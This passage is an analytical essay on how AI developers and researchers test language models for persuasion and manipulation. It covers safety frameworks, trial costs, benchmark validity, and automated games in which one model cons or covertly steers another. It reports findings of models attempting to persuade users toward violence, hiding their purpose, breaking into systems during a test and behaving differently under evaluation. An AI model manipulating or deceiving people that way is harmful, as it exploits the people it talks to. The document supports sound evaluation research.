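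DeepMind chose a narrower target than OpenAI did in 2023. Its threshold concerns manipulation, so a model that wins arguments with accurate evidence might not reach it. This makes it somewhat easier to separate danger from usefulness, but evaluators must now judge how a model persuades as well as how much it sways people. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, also lists the threshold under misuse. The wording fits cases where a person directs the model, such as a campaign manager telling it to mislead voters, better than cases where a model manipulates its users unprompted.

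According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes company policies, DeepMind must prepare a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body has to approve it before general release. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation level "exploratory", so it's too early to consider it as firm as the levels for weapons or hacking.

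Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that similar frameworks at other labs did not cover persuasion, and this would apply to Anthropic's. He wrote that before DeepMind's change, and his remark does not establish what Anthropic's rules cover now.

The European Union has gone further than any of these companies by setting a list of dangers that doesn't depend on a company's own choice. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, Goldman and Kahn reported.

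Because of the code, OpenAI's safety documents cover manipulation again. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of ability, with examples, for hacking and for weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

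### Where OpenAI's rules stood in late 2026

When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into outside systems during a test, OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of that framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The stated reasons concerned hacking and the containment of models, and persuasion doesn't appear in eWeek's account.

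The same priorities dominate OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that after a release, OpenAI's investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or the illicit copying of models, and for cases where a model itself misbehaves. That list doesn't include influence campaigns, though OpenAI had reported on two the month before.

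EconoTimes covered the document in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and also reported the ratings for the company's newest models that week. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra was rated High for AI self-improvement. Those are the only three tracked categories, so neither model has an official rating for persuasion.

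### One result under four sets of rules

To see how much depends on these lists, suppose a company tests a new model shortly before a national referendum. A single conversation in which the model makes misleading claims moves people 25 points towards the side it argues for, and 15 of those points remain a month later. In the same test, the country's best-known campaigner moves people by 12 points.

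| Rules | Classification of the result | Consequence for the release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Probably high | No release until safeguards bring the score down to medium |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No category | None required |
| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | Harmful manipulation, with no tiers | No threshold to cross; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Probably reaches the manipulation level | Safety case and internal approval before general release |

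DeepMind's staff would still have to decide whether a referendum is one of their high-stakes contexts and whether 25 points is a substantial change. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the company for relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. A company that wanted to release the model could argue that results from paid participants in a chat window don't show how the model would affect voters.

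OpenAI's managers could hold the model back even though the 2025 framework doesn't require it. They could instead release it, rely on the ban on political manipulation, and never publish the 25 points.

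## Why testing favours tasks with checkable answers

A company whose safety framework has no threshold for persuasion could still test for it. Companies report scores for many abilities, such as mathematics and general knowledge, that aren't on their lists of dangers. But those tests take little work to repeat once someone has built them, while a persuasion trial needs new conversations with people for every model.

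### What a rerun costs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can give each new model the same test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or under $2 each. The researchers spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. Setting up a single benchmark could previously take someone a week, but with the new software, one command could run a test and update the rankings.

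The leaderboard has since grown. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs at about $46,000, an average of about $190 per run. Each run tests one agent (a model with software that lets it act) on one benchmark.

For the trials against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues needed approval from an Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the AI Security Institute. They registered the plan for each experiment in advance and paid participants about £12 an hour. They opened the chat platform in four-hour windows so that participants and human persuaders would be online together. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Much of this work was only necessary because of the human persuaders, so a trial that compared AI models with each other would be quicker, but it would still need new conversations for each model.

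### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

**n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − r²) / δ²**

- n is the number of people in each group.
- δ (delta) is the smallest difference between the two averages that the trial should be able to detect.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of people's final attitudes within each group.
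- r is the correlation between people's attitudes before and after the conversation. At 0, the earlier answer is no help in predicting the later one, and at 1 it predicts it perfectly.
- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, so that two equally persuasive models would seem to differ in only one trial in 20.
- 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

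The formula comes from the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. This standard error equals the square root of 2σ²(1 − r²)/n, where the 2 is there because both averages contain chance error. To meet both standards, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose σ is 25 points on the 100-point scale, and an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is at least 2 points more persuasive than the last one. If the evaluator measures attitudes only after the conversation, r is 0 and each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 people. If the evaluator also measures attitudes beforehand, and the two measurements correlate at 0.8, then 1 − r² is 0.36 and each group needs about 880 people.

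| Difference to detect | People per group, final attitudes only | People per group, adjusting for earlier attitudes (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,530 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 14 points | 50 | 18 |

Because the formula divides by δ², halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. The difference in the last row is close to the effect that AI models had in the trials against experts. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can shift opinions that far could find out with 50 people per group. It takes hundreds or thousands to tell whether one model is slightly more persuasive than another, which a company needs to know to track progress from one release to the next.

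Lasting effects are even harder to measure. Months after the conversations with experts and AI models, the AI's lead over the human persuaders was only 1.5 points. Detecting that lead would take about 1,570 people per group if the correlation were still 0.8, and more if the correlation had fallen, as it probably would after so long. Only about 69 percent of the policy participants answered the follow-up survey, and at that response rate a trial would need to start with nearly 2,300 people per group.

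A leading AI company could easily afford to pay the participants for each major release. At £12 an hour, a 25-minute session would cost £5 per person, so two groups of 880 would cost about £8,800, before the recruitment site's fees and the researchers' salaries. That is several times the price of running one agent on nine benchmarks, but the time and the specialist staff are probably harder to find than the money.

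### Results that arrive after the model

Companies usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model. Large persuasion trials have taken much longer to appear:

| Model version | Released | First results from a large persuasion trial | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | July 2025 | 11 months |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | March 2025 | July 2025 | Under 4 months |
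| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | June 2026 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |

Kapoor and colleagues published results for Claude Opus 4.1 in October 2025, two months after its release. The first experiment against experts, which used the same model, began that month.

These delays include the time it took to analyse the data and write the papers, and academics often start work on a model only after its release. A company could test a model privately before release and have an answer within weeks. But outsiders who depend on published trials usually read about a model that its developer has already updated or replaced.

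### What benchmarks cover

If checkable tasks are cheaper to test, benchmarks should contain many of them, and the evidence suggests that they do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks for *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They had a language model match a sample of the tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities, and human checkers agreed with about 90 percent of its choices.

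Most of the tasks in the 43 benchmarks fell under computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6 percent of American jobs. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the tasks and legal work for 0.3 percent, although most of the work in both fields is digital. The benchmarks mostly tested getting information and working with computers. They barely covered "Interacting with Others," a broad category of work activities that includes selling, negotiating and caring for people, and only two were mainly about social situations. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to "methodological convenience," because benchmark builders favour work that is easy to describe in written instructions and easy to check.

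The study covers only benchmarks for agents doing work, so it leaves out persuasion trials and most tests of chatbots. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice. Only 642 questions, about one in 300, concerned manipulation, persuasion or deception. The share would have been even smaller if they had also included coding and mathematics benchmarks.

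However, the same six benchmarks had only 31 questions about hacking and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and companies test for those dangers anyway, with specialized tests. Companies may therefore still test for an ability that public benchmarks rarely cover, but someone has to build a separate test for it. Safety frameworks give companies a strong reason to do this for hacking and weapons.

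### What a score is evidence of

Prandi and colleagues also reported that 88.2 percent of the questions covered the risk of harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these questions were counted because they tested related tendencies, including stating falsehoods and showing bias. Many were ordinary exam questions, where a wrong answer counted as a falsehood. Getting a chemistry question wrong shows that a model can be mistaken, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the model could manipulate a voter.

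The problem is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have to infer traits such as intelligence from answers because they can't observe them directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81 percent of the benchmarks used exact matching, in which an answer scores only if it is the same as the stored one, and 41 percent used only that method. Human ratings were used in 13 percent and were the only measure in 1.8 percent, or about eight benchmarks.

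Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. A test with checkable answers can be scored reliably without measuring the intended ability. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Stanford researcher Reuel gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented a score of 87 percent on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, but Reuel objects that the questions cover only three subjects and don't necessarily require reasoning.

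Persuasion trials have to meet the same standard. Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, three of which are useful here. Content validity requires a test to cover all the important parts of an ability, and a short chat about housing policy leaves out most of social competence. Predictive validity requires the score to forecast later performance, which is doubtful when a model's effect on opinions doesn't predict how many signatures it gets. Discriminant validity requires the score to differ from scores for unrelated abilities, but a persuasion score that depends mostly on how many facts a model can supply may track its general knowledge.

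Narrow tests also affect what companies build. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game in which an evaluator publishes tests and a developer chooses the model that will score best. They prove that if fixed, public tests leave out some abilities that matter to society, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer will choose the best model for society.

In a hypothetical example, version A of a model scores 90 on coding and 40 on noticing that a user is distressed, while version B scores 85 and 80. If the two abilities matter equally, B is better, with an average of 82.5 against 65. But if the published tests cover only coding, the developer will release A.

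Truong and colleagues propose choosing the test at random and keeping the choice secret. If the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the test will be about distress, A's expected score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75, and B's is 83.5, so the developer will release B. This remedy becomes less effective if the evaluator keeps drawing from the same tests, because developers learn what to expect. It also requires developers to believe that the neglected skill might be tested, which is hard if nobody seems able to build a test for it.

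### Whether evaluators measure the skills they have

Apart from cost, another possible reason for the gap is that most evaluators trained in technical fields, so they notice and value technical skills. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument that people who can build benchmarks may not know enough about psychology, education or law to see which effects on people matter. Clinicians, teachers and legal scholars may know this but be unable to build a benchmark.

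*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, cites interviews and similar research which found that benchmark makers' shared assumptions and commitments deeply shape the benchmarks they produce. It also cites a study that compared medical benchmarks with the stated needs of doctors and other practitioners and found that most of the benchmarks failed to meet those needs. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use, likewise warns that benchmarks reflect their creators' biases and social position.

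There is little direct evidence that evaluators' training leads them to favour tasks with checkable answers. The medical comparison suggests that builders and users want different things, but not that the builders' training is the cause. There seems to be no good count of evaluators by field of training, and no experiment comparing the tests that psychologists and engineers design on the same budget. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed all came from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, but only because the reviewers searched nowhere else.

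Some of the coverage data doesn't fit well with the argument that evaluators simply value technical skill. Architecture and engineering are technical fields in which 71 percent of the work is digital, yet they accounted for only 0.7 percent of the tasks that Wang and colleagues examined. Evaluators who valued technical skill in general would presumably have tested these fields more. The data fits better with the narrower argument that programmers test programming. It also fits better with the explanation that evaluators favour tasks with checkable answers, since a program can test code far more easily than it can judge a building plan.

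ImpactBench suggests that both explanations are partly right. Its team includes researchers from business schools and an institute for the psychology of technology, and they chose 809 measures of how a model treats people, many of which a team of programmers might not have thought of. But they tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, which wasn't practical with human participants, so they used simulated users and an AI judge.

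A shortage of suitable test designers may add to the problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard tests of professional judgement require someone who knows the field, can make judgements that are hard to write down as rules, understands how AI fails and can design a valid test. Few people meet all four requirements. The argument is theoretical, but it applies well to persuasion, where a good canvasser may know nothing about experiments and even a good programmer may have no experience of running them on people.

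Companies also need a reason to make the effort. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed developers and found that they gave low priority to disclosing social impacts unless doing so helped customers adopt the product or met a legal requirement. The study covered topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, so it is only indirect evidence about persuasion. Still, OpenAI began addressing harmful manipulation in its safety documents again to comply with the European code, which fits this pattern.

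There is stronger evidence that the gap comes from cost and ease of checking than from evaluators' backgrounds. But backgrounds also affect cost, because a team that has never recruited participants or applied for ethics approval will find a persuasion trial slower and more expensive than a team of psychologists would.

### Whether scarce practice makes models weak persuaders

Evaluators would miss little by leaving persuasion out of their tests if models were bad at it, and there is a reasonable argument for expecting them to be. Persuasion is hard to practise for the same reason it is hard to test. A model learning to code can attempt huge numbers of problems while a program checks its answers. To practise persuasion, it needs people to talk to, or simulated people who may not react as real ones would. Models learn about people mostly from text and from training based on human preferences,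 which could teach them to predict what people think without teaching them what to say to change someone's mind.

The trials contradict this conclusion, at least for short text conversations with strangers. Professional canvassers with experience of thousands of conversations changed opinions little more than half as much as the AI did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

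The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from supplying more information, which isn't a social skill. But even when restricted to human speed and length, it performed as well as some of the best debaters in the world, which a persuader badly short of practice shouldn't be able to do. The participants' ratings also suggest that its advantage wasn't purely informational. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. It also lowered their sense of being understood by about 7 points, so longer and faster replies may have helped the AI seem attentive as well as informed.

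The *Science* trial is a more direct test because Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a kind of practice. Training two open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. When a second model trained on real conversations picked each reply, the open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the leading commercial ones gained only 0.6.

The leading models may have gained little because ordinary training had already taught them most of what such practice can teach, or because the method was weak. The second model could only choose among replies the chatbot had already written, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading models' replies may have been too similar to leave much choice. Practice also did little for the human debaters, who already had years of experience. About eight hours of coaching added 1 point to their effect,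 which could have been chance.

Practice data may also be cheaper than the argument assumes. Conversations in the *Science* trial lasted nine minutes on average. At £12 an hour, paying people for the 56,283 conversations that trained the second model would cost about £100,000, which a large AI company or a national political campaign could afford.

The argument is stronger for skills that take months to show results, such as keeping a friend's trust or holding an alliance together. A model can get feedback on a conversation about housing policy within minutes, but an alliance may not fail until long after the remark that damaged it. Even so, practice at these slower skills may not stay scarce. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some return to the same subject for months. If developers trained models on records of which replies had changed people's minds or kept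 them coming back, the models could get far more practice than any trial has given them.

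## Simulated people and AI judges in place of human participants

Evaluators who can't recruit new participants for every model often use language models instead. In a fully automated persuasion test, the evaluator gives one model a goal and tells it to persuade a second model, the simulated participant. The second model receives a short description of its situation or opinion. The two exchange messages for a set number of rounds, and then an AI judge or a fixed rule scores the outcome.

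### Two games from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes two such tests, which OpenAI used while persuasion was still on its list of tracked dangers. In MakeMePay, OpenAI tells one model that it is a successful con artist talking to someone who has just received money, and tells the other, the mark, that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model playing the con artist, always with GPT-4o as the mark, and counted the payments.

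GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57 percent of its conversations, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, but it often asked for only $2 or $3. Another OpenAI system, deep research, collected the most money, 21 percent of the $100,000 on offer. At $3 each, GPT-4.5's 570 payments would have totaled $1,710, less than 2 percent. Which model looks more manipulative therefore depends on whether evaluators count payments or dollars.

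In MakeMeSay, one model, the manipulator, receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to make another model, the target, say it. Afterwards the evaluator explains the game to the target and asks it to guess the codeword. The manipulator wins only if the target said the word first and can't identify it as the codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of the time and deep research 24 percent. A high score shows that a model can steer a conversation while hiding its purpose, which is useful for manipulation, but the target can say "crate" without changing any belief.

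OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, meaning roughly as persuasive as a randomly chosen person, though neither game compared it with people. It also wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because the real influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, neither of which is part of a single game with GPT-4o.

### Testing whether a model will try

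Automated tests are more convincing when they measure a model's willingness to persuade instead of its success. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. It covers 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. The simulated participant starts out disagreeing, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the persuader usually gets three turns. An AI judge labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and another model identifies refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated participant changes its mind.

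This test revealed a gap in the models' safeguards that an evaluator who tested only direct requests would have missed. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with acts such as mass murder or torture. When instructed to persuade a user to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages themselves, leaving out plain refusals. The judge matched their majority verdict 84 percent of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, so researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

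**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here the observed agreement was 84 percent and chance alone would have produced about 53 percent, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.66. The three researchers agreed with one another at 0.57 on a similar measure, so the judge was probably about as reliable as another person.

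The same judge was very poor at grading the strength of a persuasion attempt. When Kowal and colleagues told persuaders to try at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judge did little better than chance at identifying the level and chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. The test therefore uses only a yes-or-no label.

Transcripts can also show which tactics a model uses. Alongside their human experiments, Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind generated conversations with simulated participants to measure how often models used manipulative tactics. They could set each participant's expertise and resistance, produce far more conversations than a human study would allow, and prompt the model to behave more aggressively than was acceptable with people.

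Researchers have good reasons to use automated tests. FAR.AI's test takes about 10 minutes per model through a company's online service, or 30 minutes on the researchers' own hardware. Anyone with the code can repeat it with the same simulated participant. It also harms nobody, and an ethics committee would probably not let researchers expose human volunteers to a skilled argument for joining a terrorist group.

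### Targets that give in too easily

Success rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how easily the simulated participant gives in. The February 2026 version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), includes results for ten models. Its definition of persuasion covers shifts in human or model opinions, but all the new results come from models persuading other models. The laboratory's experiment with people dates from an earlier version.

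In the first new test, the persuader tries to reverse a simulated voter's attitude, and any movement in the intended direction counts as a success. In the second, it tries to manipulate a vote. The table shows the success rates for four of the ten persuaders.

| Persuader | Attitude reversal | Vote manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
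| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 82.2% | 94.4% |

ByteDance's Doubao ranked last of the ten models in the first test and first in the second. The rates are also remarkably high for attempts to change opinions. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai attribute this to a "compliance-obedience bias" in the models that play the targets, because training rewards models for pleasing users and not for resisting manipulation.

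The researchers then trained two target models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. With the same persuaders, the smaller target's average shift in opinion fell from 3.56 to 1.34 points, or 62 percent. A model's score in such a test therefore depends as much on the target as on the persuader. The lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because the training rewarded the target for holding its position, which real people don't always do.

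### Simulated people compared with real ones

A direct check is to give a model the same arguments that real people have read. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models then played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

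The models were wrong in 41 to 46 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Their agreement with the real posters (kappa) ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, with the best result from GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study. Some posters may have changed their minds later in the discussion, which would make the models look slightly worse than they were. The models also had no information about the posters beyond the post itself.

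The models differed most from people in their response to emotion. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded 42 percent of the real posters, but the models accepted an average of only 24 percent of these replies. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies, 1 percent of the total. Replies that combined emotion with the writer's experience or authority worked somewhat better on the models than on people.

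*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave the models more information about the people they were simulating. The study asked 391 British participants to rate their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant individually, using details of the person's background, personality and real starting view.

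Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in predicting people's final views, but the typical error for an individual was 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated views also changed more often than people's views did, but by smaller amounts. When the starting view had to be inferred from a person's background and personality, all six models failed to reproduce the final views, so an evaluator can't solve this problem by adding those details to the prompt.

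Pohl and colleagues also asked which comments were most convincing, and the models' rankings had almost no relation to the participants'. People disagreed a lot, so no simulation could have matched all of them closely. But each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating, so it also failed to reproduce the variety of human reactions.

### AI judges compared with human ones

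Some tests use an AI judge to rate the persuader's messages directly. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these judges with people. The researchers developed a persuader that openly discusses how likely it is to be honest, so that the listener can decide how much weight to give its claims. One version set out the probabilities and calculations, and another made the same case in everyday language. They compared both versions with two ordinary approaches.

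In blind comparisons, 25 AI researchers favoured the everyday version overall, especially for its emotional resonance. Four AI judges, including GPT-5, leaned towards the version with calculations because of its structured logic. The human raters were a small, unusual group, and they judged how persuasive the messages seemed, not whether they had changed their own minds. In the large political trials, facts persuaded people better than stories or appeals to values, so a judge that prefers structured logic isn't always wrong.

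A follow-up experiment suggests that models respond partly to the appearance of rigour. He and colleagues sent messages with correct, incorrect or irrelevant calculations to a model that knew the theory behind the method. It accepted 80 percent of the proposals with correct calculations and 56 percent of those with incorrect ones, so it noticed mistakes. But it also accepted 75 percent of those with calculations that had nothing to do with the decision. Some of the human raters said that visible calculations gave the persuader a sense of authority.

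Another way to automate the judging is to score debates by formal rules. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Software classified each statement as a move, such as a claim, a reason or a concession. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people chose the more persuasive debater in 9,702 comparisons of short excerpts.

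The nine AI versions took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The two rankings ordered 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters differently, or 38 percent, where unrelated rankings would differ on about half. Their agreement was 0.410 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. The formal result is weak evidence for that, because each model judged for itself whether it had conceded. A model could avoid losing by never conceding, or lose a debate it had argued well by conceding too readily. The crowd's ranking fits better with the trials against experts, in which AI models changed more minds than champion debaters did. Human judges also make errors, but here an evaluator relying on the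 formal score would have underestimated the models.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

Running more conversations makes random errors matter less, because they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct errors that AI judges share. Most language models learn from similar text and similar human ratings, so a persuader may have learned to write in the style that an AI judge has learned to reward. If so, the test would overstate the persuader's effect on people.

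Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Suppose the typical error of one judge is σ points, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of m judges is then:

**typical error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)**

If each judge has a typical error of 10 points and the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five judges reduces the error to 4.5 points and averaging 100 reduces it to 1. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error to 7.7 points and averaging 100 reduces it only to 7.1.

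There is good evidence that models share errors. Every pair of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested agreed more closely (kappas of 0.190 to 0.548) than any model agreed with the real posters. The models also responded weakly to emotional appeals, which fits the preference for structured logic that He and colleagues found. If that pattern is general, automated tests will underrate a model that persuades through warmth and overrate one that persuades by sounding authoritative.

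The evidence that shared training consistently inflates scores is much weaker. In the Reddit study, four models were too easily persuaded, three were too resistant and one made both errors about equally often. When asked to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight were too resistant. So a small change in the instructions can reverse the direction of the error.

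Kowal and colleagues had five models judge the same GPT-4o messages on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o counted attempts to persuade in 64 percent of its own messages, and the other judges' figures ranged from 56 to 65 percent, so it wasn't clearly more lenient or strict with itself than they were. The judges only identified attempts to persuade and didn't assess whether they worked. None of these studies checked whether judges from the persuader's own model family overestimate its effect on real people more than other judges do.

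A broader comparison suggests that models' persuasion rankings depend heavily on the task. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, on the same 15 models, using the same simulated participant and AI judge wherever a test needed one. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Seven models came first in at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another.

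The weak agreement between the tests is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals, which were scored as zero, lowered agreement by about a quarter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, and most of them gave higher scores to models with high general ability. The manipulation tests did not agree with those tests or with each other. A developer that publishes only one score could therefore make a model look highly persuasive or hardly persuasive, depending on which test it picks.

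Automated tests could still save money by helping evaluators choose which messages to try on real people. This works only if simulated participants and real people find roughly the same messages convincing, which they didn't in the British study.

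## How instructions, refusals and research ethics limit what a test shows

Even a trial on real people measures only what the researchers got the model to do and allowed it to do. Suppose a chatbot meant to persuade residents about a street closure shifts their views by just 2 points. It may argue badly, but a refusal to take sides, a vague prompt or a ban on inventing facts could also produce that result. If one of these limited the model, a dishonest campaign could shift views much more with it.

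### When a refusal looks like weakness

OpenAI tested two of its 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, before and after the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The *o1 system card* gives the results on the two games described earlier and on ChangeMyView, a test of written arguments.

| Test | o1-preview, before | o1-preview, after | o1-mini, before | o1-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
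| MakeMePay: conversations that ended in a payment | 25.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| MakeMeSay: games won | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.1% | 38.9% |
| ChangeMyView: chance of outscoring a human reply | 75.7% | 81.8% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

An evaluator who saw only the safety-trained version of o1-mini would conclude that it could hardly con anyone. OpenAI attributes the fall in payments mainly to refusals. Scores in the codeword game fell less, probably because the game looks harmless. OpenAI notes that telling a model to play a game doesn't break its rules. The ChangeMyView scores rose slightly after safety training.

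A model that refuses a task sometimes gets no score. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) left the safety-trained version of o1 out of a comparison of political messages because it refused to write them, and one model also refused in a trial on conspiracy beliefs. Results from both versions are useful because the one with safety training is closer to what ordinary users get, while the one without it is closer to what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

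Refusals are easy to see in a transcript. Weak prompting is harder to spot, because the model does what the prompt asks and evaluators can't tell how much better it would have done with a different prompt. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* therefore describes its results as probable lower bounds on ability. In the *Science* trial, extra training did make some models much more persuasive. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

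### What researchers may not do to participants

Research ethics rules restrict what a model may do in a trial, even if it is well prompted and does not refuse. Researchers may not cause participants real harm or exploit especially vulnerable people, such as someone in a mental health crisis. They may deceive participants only if they have good reason and explain the deception afterwards. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants have to know about potential risks, even low ones.

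Research ethics rules exclude the cases that worry evaluators most. An investment fraudster tries to take victims' savings, doesn't debrief them and may seek out people who are lonely or ill. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so an ethical trial can't reproduce the conduct the Act bans.

Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind accept this limit. They use small losses as an indicator of larger risks, and argue that low-level harm to many people could add up to serious harm to society. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that nudges millions of people, but weaker for fraud, because someone who gives up £1 after a sales pitch might be far more careful with £10,000.

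### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

DeepMind's study is the most thorough attempt so far to measure manipulation within these rules. Its nine experiments on the company's model Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, finance and health. There were 10,101 participants, with 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

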